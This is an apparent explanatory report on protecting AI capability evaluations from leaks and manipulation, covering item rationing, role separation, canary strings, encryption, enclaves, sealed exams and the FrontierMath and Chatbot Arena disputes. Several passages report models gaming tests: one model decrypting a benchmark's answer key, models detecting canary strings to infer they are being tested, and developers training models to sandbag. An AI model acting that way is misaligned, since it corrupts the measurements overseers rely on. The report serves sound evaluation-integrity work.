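How much precision a test loses under exposure limits depends on how many good items the bank has in reserve. In the military test, the arithmetic and vocabulary pools were not precise enough for people of middling ability under the limits, and the developers had to add questions. Capping the most frequently chosen items also doesn't bring the neglected ones into use. With a cap of 35%, Eggen's simulated test still left 63% of the bank unused. Adding some randomness to the choice of items, mostly early in the test, fixed this but required about one extra item per candidate. *A comparative study of item exposure control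 methods in computerized adaptive testing* (2003) also found a clear trade-off between controlling exposure and measuring precisely.

Georgiadou, Triantafillou and Economides (2007) point out in *A Review of Item Exposure Control Strategies for Computerized Adaptive Testing* that the simulations take a long time and that organizers must rerun them whenever the pool changes. Removing even one leaked item can make the old probabilities wrong. An overall cap can also hide heavy exposure within one group, because an item shown to 20% of all candidates may go to nearly everyone at one level of ability. Some later methods set a separate limit for each ability level.

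A cap mostly slows an organized group rather than stopping it. Suppose each thief remembers a third of the questions they see. An item shown to 60% of candidates then has a 20% chance of leaking through each thief, and a 67% chance of leaking once five thieves have taken the test. Showing the item to only 20% of candidates cuts the five-thief figure to 29%. After 20 thieves, the chance of a leak is 99% without the cap and still 75% with it. Yi and colleagues found the Sympson–Hetter method the most vulnerable to organized theft of the three they tried. According to FairTest, an ETS test designer wrote before the GRE launch that no amount of exposure control could stop an organized group from memorizing and sharing items.

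### Rationing items in AI evaluations

Most AI question sets are not adaptive, and every model gets every item. An evaluator could instead give each new model a random 100 items from a bank of 300. But if the developer runs the model on its own servers and keeps the logs, it has a record of all 100 items, so *k* is 100. The developer would have about 70% of the bank after three models and about 87% after five.

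The smaller sample also makes the result noisier. A model that can solve 40% of such questions reaches the earlier example's 45% threshold by luck about 4% of the time on 300 items, and about 18% of the time on 100. Matching the samples for difficulty, as the military test does with its forms, would remove some of this noise, but the evaluator would have to run the items on models to learn how hard each one is for them, which exposes the items.

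Rationing test items protects the test for a few rounds at most if the developer can read the prompts. It does more to limit leaks by the people who write, check and grade the items.

### Separating questions, answers and results

Compartmentalization applies the same idea to everyone who works on a test. Besides dividing up the items, the organizer can keep five kinds of information apart:

- **Questions.** A leaked question lets a developer prepare, but the developer still has to find the answer. For a hard biology question that may take an expert.
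- **Answers.** An answer key without the questions is worth less, though a list of technical terms can give away which topics the test covers.
- **Scoring rules.** These show what earns credit on a written answer. Someone who has them could train a model to include the right points without improving its ability much.
- **Model identity.** A grader who knows which company made a model might be kinder or harsher to it. Clinical trials hide who received which treatment for similar reasons.
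- **Results.** If graders see the running total, they may go back over borderline answers until the score lands on the side of the threshold they prefer.

Some exam authorities isolate people as well as documents. China keeps the people who write its university entrance exam, the gaokao, in a closed location without phones or internet access until the exam is over. This works because the questions only need to stay secret until candidates have taken the exam.

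An AI evaluator who wants to reuse the same questions for two years can't keep biologists isolated for that long. Isolation would suit a one-off test better, in which experts write new questions over a week, the evaluator runs the model before they leave, and nobody uses the questions again. Repeating this for every release would be expensive, and many specialists with laboratories to run would refuse. Isolation also wouldn't help with questions that are hazardous in themselves.

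### A division of roles for a 300-item biology test

Suppose an organizer wants 300 biology questions with short written answers. Fifteen experts write 20 questions each. Ten others review 60 each, so every question has two reviewers. One person runs the test on the model, and another holds the answer key and scoring rules. Ten graders mark the model's answers to 30 questions each, and they see a code in place of the model's name.

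| Role | People | What each one sees | What each one could leak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writer | 15 | 20 questions with answers | 7% of the test |
| Reviewer | 10 | 60 questions with answers and scoring rules | 20% of the test |
| Operator | 1 | All 300 questions, the model's name and its responses | Every question, but no official answers |
| Key-holder | 1 | All answers and scoring rules, by item number | The whole key, but no questions |
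| Grader | 10 | 30 questions with scoring rules and coded models' responses | 10% of the test, and any hazardous responses |
| Analyst | 1 | Item numbers, marks and model codes | Scores, but no questions or model names |
| Registrar | 1 | The list that matches codes to models | Which models are under test |

The analyst and the registrar combine their information only after grading has closed.

If a model can truly solve 40% of the questions, a leak of one writer's batch would raise its expected score to 44%, a leak of one grader's batch to 46%, and a leak of one reviewer's batch to 52%. With the threshold at 45%, only the writer's leak would probably leave the decision unchanged. If the organizer assigns reviewers at random, three reviewers who compared notes would know about 160 questions, enough to raise the score to 72%. The operator's leak could raise it to 100% if the buyer solved every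 question, so the operator's job needs the tightest controls.

The division also makes a leak easier to trace. If a question becomes public with its scoring rule, the likely suspects are two reviewers and a grader, unless the operator and the key-holder worked together. If all 39 people had shared one folder, all of them would be suspects. A shorter list of suspects doesn't prove who leaked the question, and someone may have stolen the file from a suspect's laptop.

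### Where the division breaks down

The plan needs 35 biologists, and an organizer who tests weapons-relevant knowledge may not find that many with both the expertise and a suitable clearance. If only six qualify, each has to write 50 questions and review 100, and so sees half the test. Any two of them together would have seen about 80% of it. They probably know each other already, and some may advise the companies whose models they are testing. Having reviewers also work as graders reduces the number of people needed without exposing more questions, as long as they grade only questions they have already seen. But a reviewer who missed a mistake in a scoring rule is likely to miss it again when applying the rule.

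Small pools of tasks are just as hard to protect. Agent tasks take far longer to build than written questions, so a test may contain only a few dozen. The audit that found cheating in 22 models used 23 cybersecurity tasks. A contractor who built three of them would know 13% of the test, and people who have spent weeks building a practice network will remember it much better than a multiple-choice question. Splitting the 23 tasks into parallel forms would leave so few in each that one lucky success could change the result.

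Small teams also tend to have one engineer who maintains the servers, loads the questions, runs the model and stores the grades. The table might list four people for those jobs even though that engineer can open every file. For that engineer, *k* equals *M*, so the pooled-memory formula gives 100% with *N* = 1. The organizer can require a second person to approve any export of the full set, and have someone outside the team read the access logs. Both measures take time and neither stops two people who agree to cheat, but they make it harder for one person to take everything unnoticed.

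Compartmentalization can also make the test worse. Reviewers who see only part of it can't tell that two questions in different batches are nearly the same, or that one reveals the answer to another. In the 300-item plan, with reviewers assigned at random, there is a 62% chance that no reviewer sees both questions in such a pair. Errors in the answer key can go unnoticed for a similar reason. The analyst may notice that every strong model gives the same "wrong" response to item 212 but can't read the question, and the reviewers who can read it don't see the marks.

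Some of this is easy to repair. Software can compare all the questions and flag similar pairs without showing anyone the full set, and the analyst can send suspicious item numbers back to the reviewers who already know them. Judging whether the test as a whole covers the right biology is harder to divide among reviewers. The organizer probably has to let one trusted editor read everything, on a machine that can't export files. That adds another person who could leak the whole test, but a faulty answer key would make the model's results wrong even if no questions leaked.

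## Canary strings, encryption and hosted testing

Dividing a test among many people protects it only while the files stay private. Researchers often publish test files so that others can check and reuse them, and a developer may then train a model on those files without ever looking for them.

### How a published test gets into training data

Developers gather much of their training text with crawlers, programs that follow links and save the pages they find. A crawler that reaches a test file on a code-sharing site saves it with everything else. It may later collect the same questions from a paper that prints a few as examples, a blog post about a model's mistakes, or another dataset that includes them.

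Testing a model on its developer's servers also gives the developer a copy of the questions. Jacovi, Caciularu and colleagues noted in *Stop Uploading Test Data in Plain Text* (2023) that most companies offering such access kept the option of training on whatever users sent. OpenAI had just begun to exclude some of this data from training, but not questions researchers had sent before March 2023 or typed into ChatGPT.

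Published results can reveal test questions. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) describes a team that tried to prevent this while working with a restricted-access science test. Its records stored a hash in place of each question, a short code computed from the text that doesn't reveal it. But a check before publication found 5,669 matches with question text across 198 files, because the model had repeated the questions in its written reasoning. The team published the derived results and kept the raw records under the same access terms as the test.

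Cleaning the training data can make a leak worse, because developers keep the pages that score highest for quality, and benchmark questions tend to look like good educational text. *Gaperon* (2025), which introduces a family of English-French models, mixed 35 benchmark documents with ordinary ones and ranked them all with four quality filters. One widely used filter ranked the benchmark documents so highly that keeping only the top 5% of pages would make a leaked one about 20 times as common. For example, one leaked page in a million would become one in 50,000.

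Leaks of this kind seem to be common. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) cites Xu and colleagues (2024), who found strong evidence of leaked test data in roughly half of the 31 models they examined.

### How a canary string works

The best-known canary string comes from BIG-bench, a large collection of language-model tasks that researchers published in 2022. The method has four steps:

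1. The test's creators generate a long random string. BIG-bench's has 32 hexadecimal digits, so there are 16^32 possibilities, or about 3 × 10^38, and nobody will produce the same one by chance.
2. They put the string in every file, usually with a request not to train on it.
3. A developer searches its training text for the string and drops every document that contains it. The search is cheap, and the developer doesn't need to know anything about the test.
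4. After training, outsiders ask the model to recite the string. If it can, at least one document with the string probably got through.

Other tests soon adopted the idea. According to *Reasons to care about Canary Strings*, many included BIG-bench's string in their own, so that a developer who filtered only for the original would still exclude these tests' files.

The last step needs care, because a model with web search can look the string up. This happened in a test of Llama 3.1 405B. The tester had to repeat the test on another site, apparently without search, and the model still gave the right string. Results can also depend on wording, as when GPT-4o mini seemed not to know BIG-bench when the tester wrote the name in capitals, but mostly recognized it in the usual spelling. So a model that fails to recite a string may still have seen it.

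### What the probes have found

Filtering for BIG-bench was incomplete from early on. Jacovi and colleagues report that OpenAI found the benchmark too compromised to use when it evaluated GPT-4. *Reasons to care about Canary Strings* lists GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 as models that have reproduced the benchmark's canary string. Nobody seems to have published a similar probe of models released later in 2026, so it is unclear whether filtering has improved.

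*Gemini 3 is Evaluation-Paranoid and Contaminated*, from November 2025, infers from Gemini 3 Pro's ability to reliably recite the canary string that Google probably trained on a broad set of benchmark data. That is possible, but the recital alone doesn't show it, because people also quote the string in blog posts and forum threads about evaluations, and a model could have learned it there without seeing any benchmark questions. *gemini 3 pro is a vast intelligence with no spine* acknowledges that the string appears in other posts, and concludes only that Google doesn't filter for it aggressively enough. Statistical tests on the questions themselves are needed to find out whether a model learned them.

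Dave Orr of Google confirmed that the company chooses not to filter on canary strings. A commenter with direct knowledge of Gemini, presumably Orr, said that Google instead removes text that contains benchmark questions, whether or not the string is there. The commenter considers this stronger because it also catches material posted without the string, such as a forum discussion of one question or a model's worked answer. Critics reply that Google can search only for benchmarks it has thought of, and that filtering on the string would be an easy way to catch the rest.

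Both sides have a point, since each method catches documents that the other misses. Question matching finds copies that have lost the canary string, but only for tests on Google's list. A canary can also protect tests that aren't on the list, as long as the string stays attached. Using both would have little downside beyond filtering out some harmless posts about canaries, and the commenter would also prefer to do both.

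Question matching has another drawback for a secret test, because the developer needs the questions to search for them. The evaluator could instead give the developer hashes of short fragments, as the team with the restricted science test did for its own check. The developer could then search without reading the test, although every match would reveal part of a question.

The case of Claude Opus 4.5 is harder to explain, because Anthropic's public statements often imply that it filters on canary strings. Two possible explanations, both guesses, are that an exact search missed a copy with a line break in the middle of the string, or that the string arrived in text written by another model.

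### How canaries fail

A canary string is a request to leave a file out of training data, and developers face no penalty for ignoring it. The string also identifies the file as a test, so anyone who wants test questions can search the web for it. Developers who honor the request may still miss copies, because people who paste a question into a forum rarely include the string, and paraphrases and translations usually omit it.

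Even a few copies of a test without the canary string can matter. Suppose 40 web pages contain the test's questions and ten of them have lost the string. Filtering on the string removes the other 30. If the ten then pass a quality filter that keeps one page in 20 overall, they make up as large a share of the training data as 200 such pages would have before the quality filter.

The string can also reveal to the model that it is being tested. An evaluator can leave it out of the questions, but in an agent task the model may open a file that contains it. A model that knows BIG-bench's string could then infer that it is in a test and behave differently. In *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (2025), Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues expect this risk to grow as models improve.

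### Encrypted files and gated downloads

Jacovi and colleagues propose encrypting test files and publishing the key next to them. They call this encryption "with a public key", meaning a published password rather than the two-key systems that protect web traffic. A password-protected zip file is enough, with the password on the same page. A person can open it in seconds, but a crawler that only collects text can't read the contents. Compression without a password isn't enough, because some crawlers unpack compressed files automatically. Jacovi and colleagues also recommend a licence that forbids altered copies, so that nobody may legally repost the questions in plain text, and they ask dataset sites not to show test items in online previews.

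Unlike a canary, encryption keeps a careless developer's data clean without the developer doing anything. But it fails if anyone who opens the file posts the decrypted questions. Jacovi and colleagues assume that developers want clean tests, and they leave cheating to other researchers. Models that use tools have since weakened the method in a way that was easy to overlook in 2023. Anthropic, quoted in *LLM subverts evaluation* (2026), describes two cases in which Claude Opus 4.6 worked out that it was taking BrowseComp and then found and decrypted the answer key.

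A gated download requires people to identify themselves and accept conditions before they get the files. This keeps out crawlers and gives the organizer a list of everyone who received a copy. CAISI similarly suggests that test developers could share written solutions to agent tasks only on request. The organizer still has to trust every approved person and the security of their computers, and the gate has no effect on copies already in circulation. As the science test showed, a user can also follow every condition and still expose the questions by publishing model answers that contain them.

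Both methods hide the questions from crawlers but deliberately show them to people. This is a more basic problem for a dangerous capability evaluation, because a question about weapons may itself contain hazardous information.

### Tests on the evaluator's own server

An evaluator can keep the test files private and release only scores. Some leaderboards publish the questions and hide only the answers. A developer can then work out the answers, perhaps without realizing that the questions belong to a test. Such leaderboards are also expensive to run, and researchers often bypass them. Jacovi and colleagues randomly picked five datasets with leaderboards and found that researchers had tested an average of 4.2 models per dataset on the practice questions instead of submitting results to the leaderboard.

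A hosted test hides the questions as well. In July 2026 NIST, the US standards agency that CAISI belongs to, announced a testing programme whose datasets developers can't access. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program* lists the programme's first subjects as quantum science, genomics and public-safety video, so the programme doesn't yet measure dangerous capabilities.

*MedPhysBench* (2026), a test of medical physics calculations, combines several defences. Every item carries a canary string. Anyone can run a set of practice questions, but software generates the 1,200 real ones from a secret key on the testing platform. A developer who wants a score asks the team to run the test. If the questions leak, the team changes the key and uses the same software to generate new ones.

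The team also published a hash of the 1,200 items. Changing one number in an item would change the hash, and nobody knows a practical way to find a different set of items with the same hash. The team can therefore prove later that it didn't change the items after seeing a result. The hash doesn't prove that the items are good or that nobody leaked them.

This design suits calculations because software can change the numbers. Fresh questions that depend on an expert's practical laboratory experience would be much harder to generate. A developer could also train a model on thousands of practice questions of the same kind, and the score would then overstate how well the model handles unfamiliar problems.

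With an open model, the evaluator can download the parameters and run the whole test on its own computers, so the developer never receives the questions. Testing a closed model requires either the developer to share its parameters or the evaluator to share its questions. Trask and colleagues know of no outside evaluator that has received a frontier model's parameters to protect a benchmark. In practice, the evaluator sends its questions to the developer's server.

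Contracts can forbid the developer from recording these prompts, and some developers offer "zero logging", a promise to keep no copy. The evaluator can't check from outside whether the developer complies. If someone forgets to switch off a debugging log or a monitor for abusive prompts, it could save the whole test, and a later team might collect those records for training without knowing what they are. Jacovi and colleagues suggest that evaluators refuse to test a model until its developer promises not to train on the questions. That may work for an academic benchmark, but if an evaluator of weapons risks refuses, the model may go on sale untested.

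Secrecy also matters more in these evaluations because the developer may want a low score. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) warns that a developer who knows the tasks could train a model to underperform on them, or to behave safely only on them. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that existing arrangements protect the evaluator's secrets especially poorly.

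### Confidential computing

Confidential computing tries to spare both sides from giving up a secret. They send the model and the questions to an enclave, a sealed-off part of a computer whose chip encrypts everything in memory so that even the machine's owner can't read it. Trask and colleagues describe a procedure that works roughly like this:

1. One party rents a machine with an enclave and starts the agreed software on it. That party can switch the machine off but has no other special power over it.
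2. The chip computes a hash of the software that is running and signs it with a secret key that depends on numbers the manufacturer burned into the chip. This signed report is called an attestation.
3. Each party compares the hash with the one it expects. Ideally it can rebuild the software from public source code and get the same hash. It also puts a fresh random number in its request, so that nobody can pass off an old report as new.
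4. The developer uploads the model and the evaluator uploads the questions, both over encrypted connections that end inside the enclave.
5. Each party reviews and approves the code that the other wants to run. The enclave then runs the test, sends the result to whoever the parties agreed on, and shuts down, which destroys the key to its memory.

The code under review may itself contain trade secrets, so the proposal lets a party black out parts of its code that use only functions on an approved list. The list can include a function that adds two tables of numbers, but not one that opens a network connection. The other party doesn't know exactly what the hidden code does, but knows it can't send the questions or the model anywhere.

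*Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, describes an early pilot with Anthropic and AISI in 2024. It used the old public model GPT-2 and five rows of a public biology dataset in place of the real secrets. With everyone on one call, the process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds. Moving the files and running the test took 1 minute and 11 seconds of that, and participants spent the rest writing, reviewing and approving the computation.

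Computing costs can still be high on older hardware. In *Attestable Audits*, Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025) ran a small open model, Llama 3.1 8B, in an enclave on ordinary processors. They had to compress the model to fit it in memory. The comparison below includes the model's accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. A token is a short piece of text, often part of a word, and a GPU is the kind of chip that usually runs AI models.

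| Setup | Tokens per second | Cost per 100,000 tokens | MMLU accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compressed model in an enclave, 4 processor cores | 1.84 | $5.80 | 51.4% |
| Compressed model, 4 processor cores, no enclave | 2.04 | $2.61 | 52.6% |
| Uncompressed model on a GPU, no enclave | 202 | $0.12 | 58.9% |

The enclave slowed the model by about a tenth, and most of the slowdown came from running without a GPU. The drop in accuracy is more worrying for a dangerous capability evaluation, because a compressed model could score below a threshold that the full model would cross. Newer GPUs have their own enclaves. Trask and colleagues, citing Nvidia, which makes the chips, say these reduce speed by less than 5%.

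The first test with real secrets on both sides came in 2026. Google DeepMind supplied Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a small commercial model. AVERI, a nonprofit that works on AI auditing, tested it with prompts from the reserve set of AILuminate, a safety benchmark. No model had ever processed these prompts, which covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear hazards, cyberattacks, hate speech and self-harm. Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran a separate test with its own prompts. *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, by OpenMined, the nonprofit that wrote the PySyft software, reports that Google could see neither the prompts nor the responses. The responses must stay private too because models often repeat the question in them.

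The "double-blind" guarantee was weaker than it sounds. Enclaves protect users on the assumption that the cloud provider and the chip maker won't work together against them. Here Google owned both the model and the cloud, and its services also signed and checked the attestation. Some of Google's code was proprietary and too hard to replace for the pilot, so AVERI couldn't inspect all of it or restrict it to approved functions. Outsiders also couldn't rebuild the operating system and get an identical copy. Trask and colleagues, many of whom work for Google, disclose all of this and say that AVERI knew about the uninspected code and accepted the setup. Isaac and colleagues state without qualification that Google cannot see the prompts, but this is true only if Google's own services and the uninspected code worked as described.

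The pilot probably protects well against accidental leaks, because the prompts never pass through the systems where a developer would normally log them. The pilot is much weaker evidence that an enclave would stop a developer determined to read the test. Using an independent cloud provider and an outside service to check the attestation would help.

Some leaks would still be possible. Researchers have repeatedly found flaws in enclave chips, and Schnabl and colleagues point out that a single broken enclave can expose both the model and the test. Running the same audit on chips from two manufacturers makes a result harder to fake but gives a thief two places to attack. Large models need many GPUs at once, and the timing of messages between them could reveal something about the model. Enclaves also can't control what people do with the results. AVERI's staff decrypted and graded the responses,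 so they could still remember or leak anything hazardous in them.

Enclaves also work poorly for tests that need the open internet, because they protect their contents partly by blocking outgoing traffic. For now, they suit sets of written questions better than long agent tasks.

### The sealed exam

In *LLM Olympiad*, Cruz and Aji (2026) keep each test secret only until the models have taken it. They borrow the idea from the International Mathematical Olympiad, where contestants know the rules in advance but not the problems.

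Outside experts first propose tasks, and may not enter a model in the same round. A small committee chooses among the proposals, checks them for overlap with existing material and puts the chosen tasks and scoring code in an encrypted archive. It then publishes a hash of the archive so that anyone can later confirm that the committee didn't change the tasks after seeing who was winning. Developers know the format and the limits on time and length, but not what kind of task to expect. They must freeze their models before the committee runs them all with the same software. After publishing the scores, the committee releases the tasks and code so that others can repeat the test and look for mistakes. If someone finds a scoring error during the round, the committee has to announce it and run every model again.

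Using each task only once removes much of the worry about logs. A developer can record every prompt, but the record is of little use because the tasks are about to become public anyway. The tasks do have to stay secret until the freeze, and the hash can't prove that they did, since a committee member could leak a task without changing the archive. Participants therefore have to trust the committee. Some tasks may also resemble material that was already on the web.

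The committee can easily enforce the freeze when it runs the model itself, but with a closed model it must trust the developer not to change the version behind the connection. Cruz and Aji suggest repeating a few questions to catch a model that changes partway through. A careful cheater could probably pass that check, and they concede that they can't detect hidden routing to another system. They propose listing closed models separately because those results deserve less confidence. This lack of verification is a serious limit for dangerous capability evaluations, since many of the most capable models are closed.

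The proposal also takes time. For a first trial, Cruz and Aji suggest five to ten tasks with 100 to 500 questions each, and on their schedule it would take roughly three or four months from the call for tasks to the end of testing. A developer who plans to release a model next week won't wait that long, so an organizer would need to keep sealed tasks in reserve, where the tasks would have more time to leak. Nobody had tried the full protocol when Cruz and Aji published it in March 2026.

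Releasing everything afterwards is the hardest part to copy in weapons-related tests. Cruz and Aji allow for delaying or partly redacting tasks that could help attackers, but some biology questions may never be safe to publish. An organizer could still publish the hash at the start and later show the archive to a few auditors with security clearance. The auditors could confirm that the tasks hadn't changed and check the scoring, but everyone else would have to trust them.

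## Developers who have seen the test or want a particular result

Encryption and sealed archives can't protect a test if its organizer has given the developer the answers. The best-documented case is FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. Mathematical skill isn't a dangerous capability, but the same thing could happen with a test of weapons-related capabilities, because developers can pay for tests and have a strong interest in the scores.

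### The FrontierMath case

Epoch AI introduced the math benchmark FrontierMath on 7 November 2024. More than 60 mathematicians had written the problems and signed agreements to keep them secret. On 20 December, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had scored 25.2%; no earlier model had passed 2%. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*, the public learned the same day that OpenAI had funded the benchmark, from a footnote Epoch added to its paper. Most contributors had reportedly believed that only Epoch would use their work.

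The following month, Epoch explained the arrangement in *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*. OpenAI had commissioned and owned 300 problems. It had the problems and solutions, except for a planned holdout of 50 for which it would get only the statements. Epoch could test any company's models and publish the scores, but it needed written permission to show the problems to anyone else. It had also needed OpenAI's permission to name its sponsor, which it received shortly before the o3 announcement. Epoch had been free to tell the mathematicians that the sponsor was an AI company, but admitted that it had not done so systematically. Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch said the institute should have pushed harder for openness from the start.

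Only a verbal agreement barred OpenAI from training on the FrontierMath problems. Nat McAleese, an OpenAI researcher, wrote that the company had not used any FrontierMath data to guide o3's development. Epoch's lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, believed o3's score was genuine but said Epoch couldn't vouch for it before running its own test.

Few critics thought that OpenAI had trained on the answers. *Some lessons from the OpenAI-FrontierMath debacle* considers it unlikely, because a model that had memorized the problems would have ruined a valuable test. It warns that a test can guide development without entering the training data, since a developer who can run it at any time can try ten changes to a training method and keep the one that scores best. One commenter replied that OpenAI could have hired mathematicians and built a similar set with little delay. That is a good reason to think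 the access did little to speed up AI progress. But the score is still in doubt, because a developer who tunes a model on one test will probably overstate its ability on others.

The economist Paul Romer disputed Glazer's argument that OpenAI had no incentive to lie about its results. In *A Harsh Lesson About the World of Tech*, he argued that in a winner-take-all market, a lie only has to last until the firm is ahead. He also called the holdout an illusion, because OpenAI would have the 50 problem statements and could pay mathematicians to solve them. There is no evidence that OpenAI did this.

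Romer predicted that OpenAI would never let Epoch assess o3 independently. Epoch did test o3 in April 2025, but it tested the version on sale, which scored about 10%. The version OpenAI had announced in December was never sold to customers. *OpenAI's o3* (Crouse, 2025) treats the discrepancy between the December and April results as a reason to scrutinize benchmarks closely, but it is weak evidence of cheating. A news report carried by BusinessGhana gives two innocent explanations: Epoch used 290 problems where OpenAI may have used an earlier set of 180, and the version on sale was smaller than the one that the ARC Prize Foundation, another testing group, had tried before release.

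### Comparing seen problems with a holdout

A holdout can show whether a developer's access to the other problems raised its score. Suppose a developer has seen 250 of 300 problems. Its model solves 150 of them, or 60%, but only 20 of the 50 in the holdout, or 40%. To find out whether luck could explain the 20-point gap, start by assuming that access made no difference. The best estimate of the model's success rate on all problems is then *p* = 170/300, or 56.7%, and the standard error of the gap is

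√[*p*(1 − *p*)(1/250 + 1/50)] = √(0.567 × 0.433 × 0.024) ≈ 0.077

The gap divided by its standard error is *z* = 0.20/0.077 ≈ 2.6. Luck alone would produce a gap at least this large, in either direction, about once in 100 tests. If the model's true success rate is 40% on both sets, it would need to have the answers to about a third of the 250 problems to score 60% on them.

Smaller gaps are easy to miss. To be statistically significant by the usual standard (*z* of at least 1.96), the measured gap has to be at least about 15 points. A true gap of 20 points would reach that about 74% of the time, one of 15 points about half the time, and one of 10 points about a quarter of the time. But a 10-point advantage on the 250 problems raises the overall score by about 8 points, which is more than was needed to cross the threshold in the earlier 200-item example of a leak.

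Adding problems that the developer can see barely helps. With 2,500 of them, the gap would still have to reach about 14 points. Increasing the holdout from 50 problems to 200 would lower that to about 9 points, but the evaluator would have to write and protect another 150.

The calculation also assumes that the two sets are equally hard, and FrontierMath shows why that matters. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* gives separate scores for GPT-5.4 Pro, an OpenAI model from 2026. OpenAI had all 290 problems in the main set (Tiers 1–3) and the solutions to 237 of them. In the harder Tier 4, it had 28 of the 48 problems, with solutions, and Epoch withheld the other 20.

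| Part of FrontierMath | Solved where OpenAI had the solutions | Solved in the holdout |
|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1–3 | 52% of 237 | 42% of 53 |
| Tier 4 | 25% of 28 | 55% of 20 |

Epoch found neither difference statistically significant. In Tiers 1–3, *z* is only about 1.4. For Tier 4, an exact test is more reliable because there are so few problems, and the test gives about a 7% chance of a gap that large through luck. Having the solutions is unlikely to make a model worse, so the Tier 4 result suggests that the held-out problems were easier or that the model was lucky on them. Luck or a difference in difficulty could also explain the 10-point gap in Tiers 1–3. An earlier result in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* also gives no sign of an unfair advantage. Of the eight Tier 4 problems that GPT-5 Pro solved, five were in the holdout, compared with about three if they had been spread evenly.

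The best way to make the sets equally hard is to write all the problems first and then pick the holdout at random. Epoch was still finishing its 50 holdout problems after OpenAI had most of the others, so the holdout may have differed in style or difficulty. If it's too late for a random draw, the evaluator can test another model whose developer has seen neither set. If that model scores 10 points lower on the holdout, difficulty probably explains about 10 points of the 20-point gap in the first example.

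On 12 June 2026 Epoch released a second version of FrontierMath after an audit found errors in 42% of the problems. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, Epoch corrected 135 problems and removed 12, leaving 338, all but 12 of them private. The errors cast some doubt on the older comparisons, because a model can lose credit for a correct solution if the official answer is wrong, and nobody has shown that the errors were spread evenly between the holdout and the rest.

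Scores on the new version are higher, though the ranking of models changed little. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) ranked Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 first, with 87% on Tiers 1–3 and 88% on Tier 4. In September OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported 98% on Tier 4, so the benchmark can no longer separate the best models well. OpenAI still has exclusive access to part of the benchmark, but Anthropic reached 88% without that access, which makes it hard to argue that high scores depend on having the solutions.

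### Publishing the best of many results

A developer who has never seen a test can still inflate a model's score by running the test many times and publishing the best result. The main evidence comes from Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard where visitors compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. Software turns the votes into a score, typically above 1,000 for a good model.

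*The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) found that Meta tested 27 private versions on the leaderboard shortly before releasing Llama 4, and that Google tested ten between January and March 2025. A developer could withdraw the weaker versions without making their scores public. Staff of Cohere, a smaller developer that competes on the leaderboard, co-wrote the paper.

Each score depends partly on ability and partly on luck, and the highest of many scores probably had more good luck than most. If several equally good versions have scores with a standard error of *s*, the best score will on average be too high by about 0.6*s* with two versions, 1.5*s* with ten, 1.9*s* with 20 and 2.2*s* with 50. With 27 versions and a standard error of 10 points, the developer's published score will on average be about 20 points too high.

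The size of this effect on Chatbot Arena is disputed. *The Leaderboard Illusion* reports two inconsistent results from a simulation. The main text gives a gain of about 50 points from 20 versions, while a summary box gives about 100 points from only ten. LMArena, which ran the leaderboard, replied in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the simulation used an arbitrary spread of scores. LMArena's own estimate was a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes. By the rule above, 11 points implies a standard error of about 5, while the two simulated gains imply spreads of about 27 and 65. Both sides therefore accept that choosing the best score inflates it, but they disagree about how much the scores vary.

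Some of the spread may also reflect real differences in quality between a developer's versions. If so, picking the highest score tends to pick a better model, and that part of the gain isn't inflation. LMArena makes this point, and says that helping developers find their best model is part of what a good benchmark does.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* also tried the method on the live site. Two identical copies of a small model scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine in between. LMArena correctly objected that the margins of error for the identical copies overlap, so their scores don't really differ. But a developer benefits from such random differences when it can submit many copies and publish one. LMArena's better argument is that people keep voting after a model's release and the new votes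 gradually reduce the effect of luck, though a weapons test that runs once before release has no such correction.

Meta also submitted a different version of Llama 4 from the one it released, customized to please human voters. Willison (2025), a programmer and blogger, quotes LMArena's statement that Meta should have made this clear. He was also disappointed that LMArena's reply to the paper did not address the complaint that developers could quietly drop their bad scores.

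The leaderboard, now called Arena, has since tightened its rules. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026) still lets developers test several private versions and see the results in confidence. But a privately tested model's score stays preliminary until enough people have voted after its release. Developers also can't stop the test of a public model once it has begun. The rules don't require anyone to publish the scores of withdrawn versions.

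Private testing also lets developers see more of the test. In the Cohere experiment, the company collected 5.9% of users' prompts with one version running and 19.4% with three.

In a dangerous capability evaluation, a developer may want the lowest score instead. In the earlier example, a model that can truly solve half the items falls below the 45% threshold by luck about 7% of the time on a 200-item test. If the developer tests it on ten separate random samples, there is about a 51% chance that at least one result falls below the threshold. The developer could then publish only that result without reporting any false numbers.

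### Low scores from weak testing

A developer can also lower a model's score by how it runs the test. A model that refuses 60 of 200 questions and solves 70 of the other 140 scores 35% if the developer counts refusals as failures and 50% if the developer leaves them out. The 50% figure may also be wrong, because the refused questions could be harder or easier than the rest. Testing a copy of the model modified not to refuse avoids the problem.

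The number of attempts matters for a similar reason, since an attacker who fails can try again. On FrontierMath's Tier 4, Epoch AI found that GPT-5 Pro solved six of the 48 problems in each of two runs, but eight across both. But when Epoch AI ran GPT-5 32 times on Tiers 1–3, the model solved only 46% of the problems at least once. If it had had at least a 20% chance of solving each problem on each run, it would have solved practically all of them. Extra attempts therefore do little for problems far beyond a model's ability. They also help less when the user can't tell which answer is right.

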